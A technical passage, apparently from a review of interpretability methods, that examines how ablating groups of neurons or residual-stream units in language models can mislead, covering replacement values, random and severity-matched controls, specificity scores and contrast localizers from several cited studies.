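Ablation can also produce misleading results by shifting the model's balance between answers. For example, the right answer might usually be "yes" on a grammar test and "no" on an arithmetic test. If one group of neurons pushes the model towards "yes" and another pushes it towards "no", ablating the first lowers only the grammar score and ablating the second lowers only the arithmetic score, even though neither group does grammar or arithmetic. Using equal numbers of "yes" and "no" answers in both tests would remove this crossover.

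Selective damage can also mislead when some tasks have a backup for the damaged part. In an example from Chater, a person with an injured right hand can still pick fruit with the left but can't write legibly on a blackboard. A person with injured legs can write sitting down but can't pick fruit. Both tasks normally use the right hand and the legs, and the double dissociation arises only because the tasks have different backups. Similarly, if a group of neurons contributes to both grammar and arithmetic but other neurons can replace it only in arithmetic, ablating it will harm grammar alone.

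## Removing a group of neurons and scoring the damage

The damage measured after ablating a group of neurons depends on which values replace their activations. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways a replacement can lower a score. Deletion removes information that later layers need. Spoofing inserts false information, so that later layers process the text as if it were a different text, or receive contradictory signals of a kind that did not occur in training. An experimenter who wants to know what the group contributes would ideally measure only the effect of deletion.

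### Choosing the replacement value

Imagine a group of neurons that records whether a subject is singular or plural. Each neuron's activation is about 3 for singular subjects and 5 for plural ones. The grammar test offers a choice between "is" and "are", with half the questions taking each, and the group plays no part in arithmetic. Four ways of ablating it might give these scores:

| Replacement | Grammar | Arithmetic | Specificity |
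|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 90% | – |
| Zero | 50% | 72% | 22 points |
| The average, 4 | 50% | 87% | 37 points |
| Value from a contrasting text | 10% | 89% | 79 points |
| Least harmful constant | 50% | 89% | 39 points |

Setting activations to zero shows what the model does when the neurons add nothing to the stream. It is easy and needs no data. But these neurons never output zero in normal use, so zeroing them removes a contribution that later layers have always received, even on texts about sums. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, warn that a drop after zeroing may therefore reflect this disruption rather than the neurons' importance. In the table, zeroing lowers the arithmetic score by 18 points, which an experimenter could easily mistake for evidence of a second role. This objection is weaker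 for models such as Meta's OPT, in which a neuron outputs zero whenever its input is negative.

Using the average keeps the group's usual contribution and removes only its variation from text to text. The average can still be a value that rarely occurs, like the 4 in this example. It also depends on the texts used to compute it. If some neurons were active on every arithmetic question and signaled to later layers that a sum was coming, their average over arithmetic questions would be high too. Replacing their activations with that average would leave the signal in place and hide their role, which an average over mixed texts would expose.

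To get a contrasting value, researchers run the model on a second text and copy the group's activations into the first run. Hanna and colleagues pair "The keys on the cabinet" with "The key on the cabinet". The copied values are ones the model really produces, and the result shows whether the difference between the two texts affects the output through these neurons. But copying also puts a singular signal into a plural sentence, so the model picks "is" and the score falls from 90% to 10%, far below the 50% that guessing would give. This 80-point drop measures how strongly the group can control the verb, and is twice the 40-point drop from losing the information alone.

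Copying activations from a contrasting text can also hide a role, because the two texts share most of their words and the copied activations may still carry what they have in common. Someone also has to write a contrasting text for each task. When the test is to complete "The conflict started in 1812 and ended in 18", experimenters change the first year to end in 01, so that every completion is equally valid. A contrasting text is hard to devise for an ability as broad as knowing French. Copying activations from a randomly chosen text avoids this work, but the copied values are more likely to clash with the rest of the sentence.

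Li and Janson propose replacing the group's activations with the constant that does least harm:

a* = the value of a that minimises g(a)

where g(a) is the average loss on the task when the group is fixed at a. In practice one starts from the average and improves it step by step by gradient descent; *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, allows up to 1,000 steps and stops early if the loss on separate texts no longer improves. The argument for this constant is short. Any replacement chosen without looking at the text, whether fixed or random, has an expected loss that is an average of values of g, and an average cannot be lower than the minimum. If zeros or averages do more damage than a*, the excess must come from spoofing, since a* gives away no more about the text than they do.

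The replacement values can cause much of the measured damage. Li and Janson tested attention heads and whole feed-forward blocks in GPT-2 on the task of naming the person who receives something. For the median component, replacing its output with the least harmful constant did 11.1% as much damage as replacing it with zeros, 33.0% as much as using its average output and 17.7% as much as using its output on random texts. Most of the damage from zeroing therefore came from the zeros themselves. The figure for contrasting texts was 88.9%, so that method nearly agreed with the least harmful constant. The contrasting texts used random new names, which withhold the right name without pointing to the wrong one, so they probably gave the model less false information than a sentence of the opposite grammatical number would.

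Even the best constant may mislead later layers a little, an effect called spoofing, since any value might affect what they compute. The best constant may also differ between tasks such as grammar and arithmetic, so the scores in one row of a damage table may come from different damaged models. That is acceptable for measuring how well the model could do each task without the group's information. But someone who wants to delete the group from a working model has to use the same constant for every task and accept some spoofing.

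### What to compare the damage with

A 30-point loss is hard to interpret without a comparison to the loss from removing other neurons. If the control is a set of random groups of the same size, the number of groups limits how strong the evidence can be. Saldaña Ulloa (2026), in *Reading Without a Reader*, zeroed the attention head most responsible for continuing repeated sequences in several small models, and compared the damage with that from 24 random heads. A head no different from the random ones would still have a 1 in 25 chance of doing the most damage, so the p-value cannot fall below 0.04. With 999 random groups, it could fall to 0.001.

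The random groups used for comparison should match the chosen group in layer and type. Damage in an early layer passes through every later one, so removing a group from layers 2 to 5 may do more harm than removing neurons scattered over the whole model, whatever the group's role. Researchers usually draw as many feed-forward neurons from each layer as the chosen group has there. It also helps to match how active the neurons are, because removing neurons that are nearly always inactive makes for a weak comparison.

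Groups of equal size can differ greatly in how much they disrupt a model when removed. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* reports that disabling just five of more than a thousand attention heads can make a model's mathematical ability collapse while leaving its general knowledge intact. A small removal can also cause much broader damage. In *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment*, Cui, Sun and colleagues (2026) zeroed the 1% of weights (not neurons) that mattered most across English, Chinese and French in six models. The damaged models were much worse at predicting brain activity in people listening to a story. In one of them, Qwen2.5-7B, perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model behaves as if it were choosing between, rose from 6.75 to about 3.8 million.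 The model's vocabulary has only about 150,000 tokens, so it did much worse than if it had given every token the same probability, which lost information alone would not explain.

Cui and colleagues also removed the same proportion of weights at random, which did less harm. They concede that this comparison doesn't settle whether the chosen weights had a special connection with brain activity or whether the model had stopped working. They suggest varying the amount of damage and comparing models whose overall language ability has fallen equally far.

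Saldaña Ulloa's study includes a control for severity of this kind. It measures how far an ablation shifts the model's probabilities for the next token, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

severity = average of Σ q(t) × ln( q(t) / p(t) )

where p(t) is the intact model's probability for token t, q(t) is the ablated model's, and the sum runs over all tokens. If the intact model gives two candidates 90% and 10%, an ablation that changes this to 80% and 20% has a severity of 0.04, and one that changes it to 50% and 50% has a severity of 0.51. For a damage table, it makes sense to measure severity on ordinary text that belongs to none of the tasks. The control might then look like this:

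| Neurons ablated | Number | Severity | Grammar loss | Arithmetic loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar group | 1,000 | 0.20 | 30 | 1 |
| Random, same size and layers | 1,000 | 0.01 | 1 | 1 |
| Random, same severity | 20,000 | 0.20 | 12 | 11 |

Removing the small random group shows that the grammar neurons matter more than most. Equally severe damage normally affects both tasks similarly, as removing the large random group shows. If removing the large group had instead lowered grammar by 28 points and arithmetic by 2, that would mean the grammar test is more sensitive to damage in general, and the grammar group's scores would not be unusual.

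### What severity matching could not rescue

Saldaña Ulloa wanted to know whether damage can separate comprehension from production in a language model, as brain injury can separate reading from writing. The experiment ablated one attention head, or one whole attention or feed-forward block, at a time. Let a be the log-probability of the correct written form, b that of a competitor, and c that of the token the model ranks first. The scores were

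comprehension = a − b

production = a − c

Saldaña Ulloa withdrew a finding that had seemed to show that production and comprehension rely on the same parts of a model. Across units of matched severity, damage to the two scores had rank correlations between 0.22 and 0.48 in three models. However, both scores include the term *a*, so anything that lowers *a* lowers both. Changes in *a* alone accounted for 96% of the variation in production damage and 57% of that in comprehension damage. Without the shared term, the correlation was 0.13, barely distinguishable from chance.

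An index meant to identify selective units failed for another reason. It put the two kinds of damage on a common scale and subtracted one from the other, so a few ablations that were far more harmful than the rest dominated the result. In GPT-2, the largest production damage was over a hundred times the median. Saldaña Ulloa tried three ways of scaling, and each time the index mostly tracked total damage, with correlations between −0.88 and −0.97. Converting the damages to ranks removed this problem, but then no real unit could stand out, because a difference in ranks could not exceed 1 on the scale used and randomly reshuffling the data produced values up to 0.96.

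An earlier version of the test counted cases in which a model could write a form but not recognise it. No such cases can exist for forms one token long, because a model that ranks a token first has also ranked it above the competing token. Saldaña Ulloa also withdrew this test, and withdrew a comparison of models with separate input and output networks because shuffling the words in each sentence hardly changed the measure used in that comparison.

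Grammar and arithmetic tests with separate questions don't share a term in this way. But the problem of scale remains, so an experimenter who ranks many groups by specificity should check that the top groups aren't just the ones whose removal did the most damage.

### Ratios, differences and combined scores

The choice of score can change how groups rank on the same results. Dividing the target loss by the off-target loss shows how selective the damage is, regardless of its size. Subtracting the off-target loss from the target loss gives the specificity in points, which favours groups with large effects.

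A third approach rewards changing one thing and leaving others alone. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RAVEL*, built a benchmark from facts about cities, people, verbs, objects and occupations. An experimenter runs a model on a sentence about Tokyo and copies part of its internal state into a sentence about Paris. If that part encodes only the continent, the model should now place Paris in Asia but still answer that Parisians speak French. The cause score is the share of cases in which the target attribute takes the new value, and the isolation score is the share in which other attributes keep their old ones:

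combined score = (cause + isolation) / 2

This example compares the three scores on two invented groups of neurons. Each task is tested with 200 questions, so one answer is worth half a percentage point. Group A has large effects and group B has small ones. In a separate copying experiment, A has a cause score of 70% and an isolation score of 95%, while B has a cause score of 8% and an isolation score of 99%. The last row shows B's scores if its off-target results improve by one answer in each experiment.

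| Group | Target loss | Off-target loss | Ratio | Difference | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 2 | 15 | 28 | 82.5% |
| B | 6 | 0.5 | 12 | 5.5 | 53.5% |
| B, one answer better | 6 | 0 | infinite | 6 | 53.8% |

If the model got one more off-target answer out of 200 right after ablation, B's off-target loss would be zero and its ratio would go from below A's to infinity. Ablation can raise a score by chance, so a second extra correct answer is possible, and it would make the ratio −12. The ratio is least stable when a group looks most likely to have only one role, because such a group should have an off-target loss near zero. The difference between the two losses changes by only half a point per answer, but it doesn't show that A did four times as much off-target damage as B. It is safest to report both losses so that readers can calculate whichever measure they want.

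If copying the activations changed nothing, cause would be about 0% and isolation 100%, so the combined score would be about 50%. In tests on Llama2-7B, Huang and colleagues found that copying the model's whole internal state at the relevant token scored about 40%. The best method, which searches for directions in the stream rather than neurons, scored 60.1% on entities it had not seen and 65.6% on prompts it had not seen. These scores look less impressive next to the 50% baseline, which is a reason to report cause and isolation separately.

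The isolation score can also penalise a change that should happen. If a model starts placing Paris in Japan, it should also place Paris in Asia, but the new continent lowers the score. *SAEBench* (2025), which uses the same two scores to test another interpretability method, avoids this in its example by checking that the model places Paris in Japan but still gives its language as French. Researchers therefore need to choose off-target tasks as carefully as the target.

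### How damage grows as more neurons go

Huang and colleagues also varied how much of the internal state they copied, from about 1% to about half. Copying more generally raised the cause score and lowered isolation. Ablation involves a similar trade-off, so a specificity score for one group size can be misleading. Suppose an experimenter ranks neurons by importance to grammar and removes more and more of them:

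| Neurons removed | Grammar loss | Average off-target loss | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 1,000 | 30 | 1 | 29 |
| 10,000 | 40 | 15 | 25 |
| 100,000 | 40 | 40 | 0 |

Removing only 100 neurons would suggest that the group hardly matters, while removing 100,000 would suggest that it isn't specialised. The grammar loss stops at 40 points because performance has fallen to chance between two answers, but losses on other tasks continue to grow. Plotting the losses against the number of neurons removed shows where the damage stops being selective. Random groups need the same curve, since performance on a fragile task falls early whichever neurons are removed.

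A 2023 experiment used such curves to measure how far two abilities can be separated in OPT and in Galactica, another family of models from Meta. The tasks were predicting the next token in the Pile (a large mixed collection of texts), in computer code, and in Python code. The experimenter recorded how often each feed-forward neuron had a positive activation on each kind of text, over about 100,000 predictions, and ranked the neurons by the ratio of their frequencies on the two kinds being compared. Attention units were ranked in a similar way, by the size of their activations. The experimenter then removed a small share of the top-ranked units, measured the activations again and repeated these steps, because other units may compensate for those already removed. The baseline was removing units at random.

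After each step, the experimenter plotted accuracy on one task against accuracy on the other. If both abilities decline together, the points follow a straight diagonal. If removal destroys code first, code accuracy drops steeply while accuracy on general text stays high. The area under the curve summarises this, on a scale where the diagonal gives 1 and the extremes are 0 and 2:

separability = 100 × |1 − area|

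For example, if general accuracy falls from 100% of its original level to 90%, 60% and then 0%, while code accuracy falls from 100% to 40%, 10% and then 0%, the area under the line joining these points is 0.175 of the square. That is 0.35 on the doubled scale, so separability is 65%.

Separability between code and general text was about 45–65% in smaller models and 65–75% in larger ones. Python was much harder to separate from other code. Separability was under 10% in the smallest model, with 125 million weights, where the chosen neurons did little better than random ones, and about 25–35% in models with 6.7 billion weights. Feed-forward neurons were easier to divide between tasks than attention heads. Removing general ability while keeping code ability also seemed to have a limit, perhaps because code contains comments in English. In *Dissecting Large Language Models*, Pochinkov and Schoots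 describe a related method that removes neurons according to their importance to one ability relative to overall performance. They conclude that both feed-forward and attention neurons are specialised, meaning that some are more crucial than others for a given task. This is a difference of degree, so a neuron can be specialised in this sense and still serve many tasks.

The experimenter listed several flaws in the 2023 work. Predicting the next token is only a stand-in for abilities people care about. The general texts included some code, which probably made the two look less separable than they are. The area covers the whole decline, including stretches where the model is too damaged to be useful, even though small changes in prediction can already mean large changes in ability. Separability is measured as distance from the diagonal, but it would be better to compare each curve with the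 one for random removal. Some curves did not fall steadily. Accuracy occasionally rose after a further removal, and in a side experiment on toxic comments, toxicity fell at first and then rebounded. The percentages also depend on how the experimenter chose the neurons. A low figure for Python may be due to the model mixing Python with other code, or only to counting positive activations being a poor way to find the neurons that matter.

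## Groups chosen because they respond to one kind of text

Counting activations is a crude way to find the neurons that matter for a task. Brain researchers have long used a more careful version of the same idea, called a localizer. To find the regions that handle language in one person's brain, they scan the person reading sentences and then lists of non-words, such as "blay" and "pront". The regions that respond more strongly to the sentences make up that person's language network. Reading non-words also requires vision and attention, so subtracting the response to them should leave only the response specific to language.

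In people, the localizer's results agree with evidence from brain damage. *The LLM Language Network* (AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues, 2024) cites studies of patients with damage only in the regions the localizer identifies. These patients lose much of their language but largely keep their arithmetic, reasoning and ability to infer what others think. The paper applies the same localizer to 18 language models.

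### Ranking units by their response

They gave each model 240 sentences of 12 words and 240 strings of 12 non-words. Models split unfamiliar words into several tokens, so they cut the inputs to 12 tokens to keep the lengths similar. For each unit they then compared the size of its activation on the two kinds of text, using Welch's t-statistic:

t = (m₁ − m₂) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

Here m₁ and m₂ are the unit's average activations on sentences and on non-words, s₁² and s₂² are the variances, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of texts. For example, a unit that averages 1.0 on sentences and 0.8 on non-words, with a standard deviation of 0.4 on both, has t ≈ 5.5. The group consists of the units with the highest t values, usually the top 1%.

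These units are the numbers in the residual stream after each layer, not neurons in the feed-forward blocks. Llama-3-8B has 32 layers and a stream 4,096 numbers wide, which makes 131,072 units, and the top 1% is 1,310 of them. This choice of unit has two drawbacks. The architecture gives individual numbers in the stream no special status, as the first section explained. Also, setting one of them to zero erases everything that every layer so far has added to that number at that position, whereas zeroing a neuron removes only one term from one layer's output.

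A ranking always has a top 1%, so the localizer returns a group whether or not the model contains anything specialised. The experimenter has to ablate the group to find out whether it matters.

### Strong results for language, weak ones for other skills

AlKhamissi and colleagues ablated the groups in ten of the models and scored them on three sets of language tests. One of these, BLiMP, consists of pairs of sentences that differ in a small detail, and the model passes if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability than the ungrammatical one. Averaging their scores over the ten models and the three sets of tests gives these losses, in percentage points:

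| Share of units removed | Chosen by the localizer | Random |
|---|---|---|
| 0.125% | 12.3 | 0.3 |
| 0.25% | 17.5 | 0.4 |
| 0.5% | 25.5 | 0.8 |
| 1% | 28.5 | 2.4 |

Removing the selected 1% of units left several models no better than chance on BLiMP. Mistral-7B continued "The quick brown fox" by repeating the word "fool" after its selected units were removed, but it still finished the sentence correctly when random units were removed instead.

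The group is necessary for language, but that doesn't show that it has no other role. AlKhamissi and colleagues acknowledge that a model without these units cannot understand its input, and so can't do any task given in words. In this respect the models differ from the patients. The group might be a language network on which every other skill depends, or it might resemble the support group in the first section's damage table, whose loss lowers every score for reasons unrelated to language. Testing the damaged models on sums written only in digits could have helped to separate these possibilities, but AlKhamissi and colleagues' damage scores for this group come only from language tests.

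As evidence that the group is selective for language, AlKhamissi and colleagues report that its units responded less to equations, C++ code and random characters than to sentences. The units also responded to shuffled sentences, and to grammatical sentences built from non-words, in roughly the way the human language network does. In another test, the researchers used the units' activations to predict the brain activity of people reading the same sentences. Small sets of chosen units predicted it better than random sets, but at 1%, the size of the group in the main ablation experiment, a permutation test found no significant difference on either of two datasets.

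They also borrowed localizers for two other brain networks. One becomes more active as a task gets harder. Its localizer contrasts 100 hard sums, which use numbers between 100 and 200, with 100 easy ones, which use numbers between 1 and 20. The other is involved in working out what people believe. Its localizer contrasts ten stories in which a character has a false belief with ten in which a photograph, map or sign is out of date.

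They tested the first group on multiple-choice mathematics questions with four options. They tested the second on short stories in which someone moves an object, sometimes while another character is away, and the model has to say where that character will look for it. The results varied widely between models:

| Test | Model | Intact | Localizer units removed | Random units removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
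| Mathematics | Phi-3.5-mini | 40.3% | 32.1% | 41.6% |
| Mathematics | Qwen2.5-3B | 48.8% | 39.8% | 39.4% |
| False beliefs | Mistral-7B | 79.2% | 64.1% | 69.6% |
| False beliefs | Phi-3.5-mini | 50.7% | 17.8% | 17.8% |
| False beliefs | Qwen2.5-3B | 81.8% | 77.1% | 46.9% |

Without the random control, a nine-point loss in mathematics for Qwen2.5-3B would look like evidence of a mathematics group. Across all ten models, the average loss in mathematics was 3.2 points for the chosen units and 1.8 for random units. On false beliefs, the average losses were 10.8 and 7.9 points.

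AlKhamissi and colleagues conclude that three of the ten models have specialised units for reasoning and four have them for social inference. They average these models separately from the rest and report significant effects. But models grouped together because they show an effect will have a larger average effect than the rest, even if the differences between models are only noise.

The false-belief result for Phi-3.5-mini probably reflects a shift towards one answer rather than a lost ability. In some of the stories, a character was present when the object moved and so has a true belief about where it is. Ablating the chosen units raised the model's score on these stories from 86% to 98%, and ablating random units raised it to 97%. A model that always names the object's current location gets every true-belief question right and every false-belief question wrong. The ablation seems to have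 pushed the model towards that answer, and such a shift can produce a misleading dissociation.

### The outlier objection

Hanna and colleagues object that the language result might have nothing to do with language. In many models, a few units have activations up to 20 times as large as those of other units in the same layer. Merely storing these outliers' values less precisely can ruin a model's performance. Hanna and colleagues argue that a method that chooses units by differences in activation is likely to pick the outliers because their activations are so large, and that setting them to zero would break the model whatever their role.

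The second step of this argument is stronger than the first. Welch's t-statistic divides the difference between a unit's average activations by a measure of how much its activations vary. Multiplying all of the activations by 20 multiplies both the numerator and the denominator by 20, so t does not change. The unit in the earlier example would still have t ≈ 5.5 if it averaged 20 on sentences and 16 on non-words, with a standard deviation of 8. Large activations alone therefore don't put a unit at the top of the ranking.

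An outlier unit can still have a high t-value if its activation varies little within each kind of text. Suppose it averages 20 on sentences and 19.5 on non-words, with a standard deviation of 0.5. Its t-value is about 11, twice that of the ordinary unit, even though its activation differs by only 2.5% between the two kinds of text. Whether the localizer selects such units has to be tested.

The scores for individual models give mixed evidence. In Gemma-2B, removing 46 units lowered the average score from 69.7% to 45.4%, as one would expect if a few of them were indispensable. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing 163 units lowered the score by only 1.6 points, and removing more units increased the loss. That looks less like the loss of a few outliers, although the outliers could have ranked lower in that model.

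The random control cannot show whether outliers caused the damage. AlKhamissi and colleagues drew the random units from those the localizer had not selected. If the localizer had selected all the outliers, no random group could contain one, and removing random units would look harmless even if the outliers caused all the damage. Drawing from all units would help little, because a random 1% of them would miss a given outlier 99% of the time.

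A better control would ablate the few largest units alone, then ablate the localizer's group without them. If the outlier explanation is right, removing the largest units should do most of the damage and removing the rest of the group should do little. Replacing each unit's activation with its own average would also help, because an outlier would stay large.

### Units from the other end of the ranking

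Two members of the original team took part in a larger test of the localizers for reasoning and social inference. In *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) tested 11 language models and five models that also accept images, with 3 to 90 billion weights. They compared the top-ranked 1% of units with the bottom 1% and with 15 random groups per model. They had the model write the letter of its choice instead of checking which answer had the highest probability.

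Across three tests of social inference and three of mathematics or visual reasoning, removing the top units did not reduce performance significantly more than removing the control units. On the mathematics questions that AlKhamissi and colleagues had used, removing the bottom units reduced performance significantly more than removing the top units or random ones.

Jamaa and colleagues describe the bottom units as the least active during the task, which makes this result sound paradoxical. But a low t-value means that a unit responds more to the control text, in this case easy sums. A unit could be very active on hard sums and still rank at the bottom because it is slightly more active on easy ones. Units that respond to easy sums may well matter for mathematics. Steady outliers could also end up at either end of the ranking, depending on which kind of text slightly raises their activation.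 Units with t-values near zero would have been a better example of units that do not respond to the contrast.

The other main finding is harder to reconcile with specialised groups. On all three tests of social inference, removing the units chosen with sums did more damage than removing the units chosen with stories about beliefs. Jamaa and colleagues do not report how removing the social units affects mathematics, so half of this small damage table is missing. Removing the units chosen with sums may do more damage to every task. Even so, the social units fail the comparison down the column, because removing another group does more damage to social inference.

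The small number of stories may explain part of this failure. With 240 texts of each kind, the example unit with averages of 1.0 and 0.8 has t ≈ 5.5. With ten of each, the same difference gives only t ≈ 1.1. Even if no unit in the model responded differently to the two kinds of story, about 1% of units would have a t-value above 2.55 by chance. Units with a real but moderate difference would therefore usually be left out of the group, and units that scored higher by chance would be chosen instead. Ten stories are enough for brain imaging, according to AlKhamissi and colleagues, but brain imaging aims to find whole regions, while this test has to pick 1,310 individual units out of 131,072.

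The mathematics localizer also selects units that respond to three-digit numbers, because its hard sums contain larger numbers than its easy ones. Jamaa and colleagues suggest adding multiplication, division, logic puzzles and memory tasks. For social inference, they suggest running a second localizer and keeping only the units that both localizers select. The second localizer contrasts 48 stories about physical or emotional pain with versions that leave the pain out. They also recommend looking inside the layers instead of only at their outputs.

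### Units for grammatical agreement

A narrower contrast avoids some of these problems. Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2026), in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, compared grammatical sentences with ungrammatical ones that differ in a small detail. They used 1,000 pairs for each of the 67 grammatical phenomena in BLiMP, and seven models with 1.5 to 7.2 billion weights. As before, the units were numbers in the residual stream.

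The selection was reliable. They split the pairs for each phenomenon in half and ran the localizer on each half separately. Depending on the phenomenon, the two resulting groups shared between 63% and 95% of their units, where chance would give 1%. They then ablated the group found with one half and scored the model on the other half, so the test sentences had no part in choosing the units. Their results, averaged over models and phenomena, depend a good deal on the size of the group and the replacement value:

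| Units removed | Replacement | Loss from chosen units | Loss from random units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | Zero | 5.34 | 0.97 |
| 1% | Zero | 7.61 | 1.68 |
| 5% | Zero | 15.17 | 12.72 |
| 1% | Average activation | 7.88 | 5.82 |

Setting the chosen 1% of units to zero did between four and five times as much damage as setting a random 1% to zero. At 5% the damage was nearly equal, probably because removing that much of the stream disrupts the model whichever units are removed.

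The effect of the chosen units also varies widely between models. The average loss is 7.61 points, but Gemma-3-4B lost 20.91, Mistral-7B 12.72 and DeepSeek-7B only 0.76. Without Gemma and Mistral, the average falls to 3.9 points, so a claim about "language models" based on the overall average would depend mainly on two of the seven models.

Kryvosheieva and colleagues ran a control that bears on the outlier objection. They took only grammatical sentences, labelled half of them "ungrammatical" at random, and ran the localizer again. If it selected units merely for being large or variable, it should have selected the same ones from each half of the data. Instead, the two groups shared 1.03% of their units, almost exactly the share expected by chance. This is consistent with size not affecting t, but it doesn't rule out outliers that respond slightly and steadily to real errors, or show what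 caused the damage.

The ablation with averages does not seem to answer that objection for five of the seven models. An outlier replaced by its own average would stay large, but Kryvosheieva and colleagues describe taking a single average over all units in all layers. In those five models this average was within about 0.0001 of zero, so replacing an outlier with it would be as drastic as zeroing it. Zeroing and averaging also gave almost the same pattern of losses in these models, with correlations of at least 0.988. The larger loss from random units in the last row of the table therefore probably comes mostly from the other two models, Gemma and GPT-2 XL.

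Their main question was whether the model uses the same units for different rules of grammar. For every pair of phenomena, they measured the share of each group's units that also belonged to the other group. (This share is larger than the Jaccard index, which is one third when two groups of equal size share half their units.) Three kinds of agreement stood out in English: between a determiner and its noun, as in "these keys", between a verb and its subject, and between a pronoun such as "herself" and the person it refers to. Groups for different phenomena within these categories shared on average 69%, 40% and 23% of their units, respectively. Groups from different agreement categories shared 15–23%, but agreement groups shared only 6–8% with groups for other kinds of grammar.

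Kryvosheieva and colleagues conclude that agreement is a meaningful category inside the models, but one of their controls makes this less certain. They replaced a noun or verb in grammatical sentences with another of similar length and frequency, which changed the meaning but broke no grammatical rule, and used the localizer to find units that responded to the change. The agreement groups shared 13.3% of their units with this control group. That is only a little less than they shared with other kinds of agreement, and more than they shared with the rest of grammar. Some of the overlap among agreement groups may therefore come from units that respond when any word is unexpected.

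The responses are also evidence against a single group for all of grammar, since no unit in any model was in the top 1% for every phenomenon. But a single unit can be far from specialised, as one unit in Gemma was in the groups for 52 of the 67 phenomena. The study reports the loss on the phenomenon each group was chosen for, so the agreement groups could still have another role. Its authors describe the overlap analyses as mainly correlational.

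### One language against another

Testing whether a group serves one language is easier than testing whether it serves language in general, because each language can act as a control for the others. An experimenter can choose a group for each language in the same way, test the same rule in every language, and fill in a complete damage table. The same design would work for groups that supposedly serve one culture or one skill, as long as the tests are comparable.

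Kryvosheieva and colleagues measured how much the groups for different languages overlap in Gemma, a model trained on more than 140 languages. The groups for English and Russian agreement shared 10% of their units on average, and those for English and Chinese agreement shared 2.2%. In a test of subject-verb number agreement across 57 languages, pairs with more similar grammar tended to share more units, with a rank correlation of 0.46 over 1,586 pairs. In a wider set of 90 languages, Serbo-Croatian and Czech shared the most units, at 72%, while some pairs, such as Tamil and Breton, shared none.

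The Russian results suggest that which units respond depends more on the language than on the type of rule. Russian agreement groups shared 16–19% of their units with groups for other kinds of Russian grammar, but only 9–11% with groups for English agreement. Some of this difference may come from the test sentences rather than the languages, since all the Russian sentences came from one benchmark and all the English ones from another. Even within English, subject–verb agreement groups found with BLiMP shared far fewer units with those found with other benchmarks than with one another.

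Overlap in response doesn't show what would happen if someone removed a group. Suppose an experimenter chose groups for three languages and measured these losses, in invented percentage points:

| Group removed | English | Russian | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 12 | 15 | 14 |
| Russian | 2 | 14 | 3 |
| Chinese | 1 | 2 | 16 |

The Russian and Chinese groups are specialised, but disabling the English group harms all three languages about equally. An experimenter would therefore conclude that the model has separate units for each language after testing only the Russian group, but the opposite after testing only the English group. The English group might be a support group that the localizer found using English text, or it might contain an outlier. Experimenters have to measure specificity for each group separately, because finding it for one language is no evidence that the others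 have it.

### When random units do as well

Researchers sometimes judge a group of neurons by whether damaging it makes a model behave like a patient. In *Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns*, Yang, Guan and colleagues (2026) used data from 278 people with aphasia, the loss of language that often follows a stroke. Each patient had tried to name 175 pictures. The researchers sorted the answers into seven categories, such as correct answers, words with a related meaning, invented words and no response. They then tried to produce the same mixture of answers by damaging LLaVA 1.6, a model that accepts images.

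The researchers multiplied the weights attached to some of the units in one layer by random factors, rather than ablating units. They varied the layer, the share of units and the amount of noise, which gave 4,000 settings, and tried each setting with 50 random seeds. For 97.8% of patients, they found a setting and a seed that matched at least six of the seven categories, within the normal variation between two tests of the same person. When they used the median over seeds instead of the best seed, the figure was 55.8%. Random matching in their simulations reached 35%.

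To test whether this close match meant that the damaged units correspond to what the patients had lost, Yang and colleagues ranked the units by how differently they responded to the various pictures and damaged only the highest-ranked ones. Using the median over 20 seeds, this matched 58.3% of patients on at least six categories, while damaging random units matched 59.4%. For 264 of the 278 patients, the best setting was the same in both versions. They conclude that the pattern of errors depends on the layer, the share of units damaged and the amount of noise, not on which units are damaged.

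The large group sizes weaken this control. Each layer has 5,120 units, and the researchers tested settings that damaged from 10% to 100% of them. At 100%, the chosen and random groups are identical, and at 60%, a random group contains 60% of the chosen units on average. The researchers list the best settings for six patients, which damaged between 30% and 90% of the units. Such a comparison could easily miss a small set of units with a special role in naming pictures. The researchers also compared only totals over all patients and left finer comparisons to later work.

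The result shows that a model's resemblance to a patient is poor evidence about what a group does. A search through 4,000 settings can reproduce many mixtures of errors even if nobody has found the right units. Similarly, the resemblance between language units and the human language network suggests that both respond to similar features of a text, but not that they use those responses for the same purpose.

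### Responding is not contributing

If a strong response to a phenomenon were a sign of importance, the phenomena with the most consistent groups should also suffer the largest losses when those groups are removed. Kryvosheieva and colleagues checked this across their 67 phenomena and found no significant relationship, with a correlation of 0.16. (Both measures are averages over seven quite different models, which could hide a relationship within some of them.)

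There is good reason to expect only a weak connection between what a unit responds to and what the model uses it for. Every layer adds its results to a stream that all later layers can read. Once an early layer has detected that a text is a list of non-words, many later units may respond to that fact as a side effect, even if nothing the model does later depends on them.

A contrast can also miss the units that matter most. Suppose a localizer contrasts "The keys are here" with "The keys is here". To choose the right verb, a model has to keep track of the plural subject, "keys". But the subject is plural in both sentences, so a unit that records this may respond equally to both, and the localizer will miss it. The units that do respond differently may only detect the mistake after it has occurred. Kryvosheieva and colleagues acknowledge that knowing grammar involves more than detecting violations.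 A contrast between "key" and "keys" would find other units, and the responses alone would not show which group the model uses to choose a verb.

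## Groups chosen by causal tracing across many tasks

A localizer ranks neurons by how differently they respond to two kinds of text, whether or not the response affects the model's answer. A better ranking would measure how much each neuron's response changes the prediction. The direct way to measure this is to run the model on one text, replace a single neuron's activation with its value on a contrasting text, and record how much the prediction changes. Doing this for every neuron in Qwen2.5-32B would take about 1.77 million runs per pair of texts. Nanda's *Attribution Patching* approximates the results with only two ordinary runs and one backward pass, the calculation that training uses to adjust the weights.

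### Estimating every neuron's effect at once

The approximation, called attribution patching, assumes that the prediction changes in proportion to any change in an activation. The backward pass gives the rate of change, or gradient, for every neuron at once. Han and colleagues use it to score neuron i as

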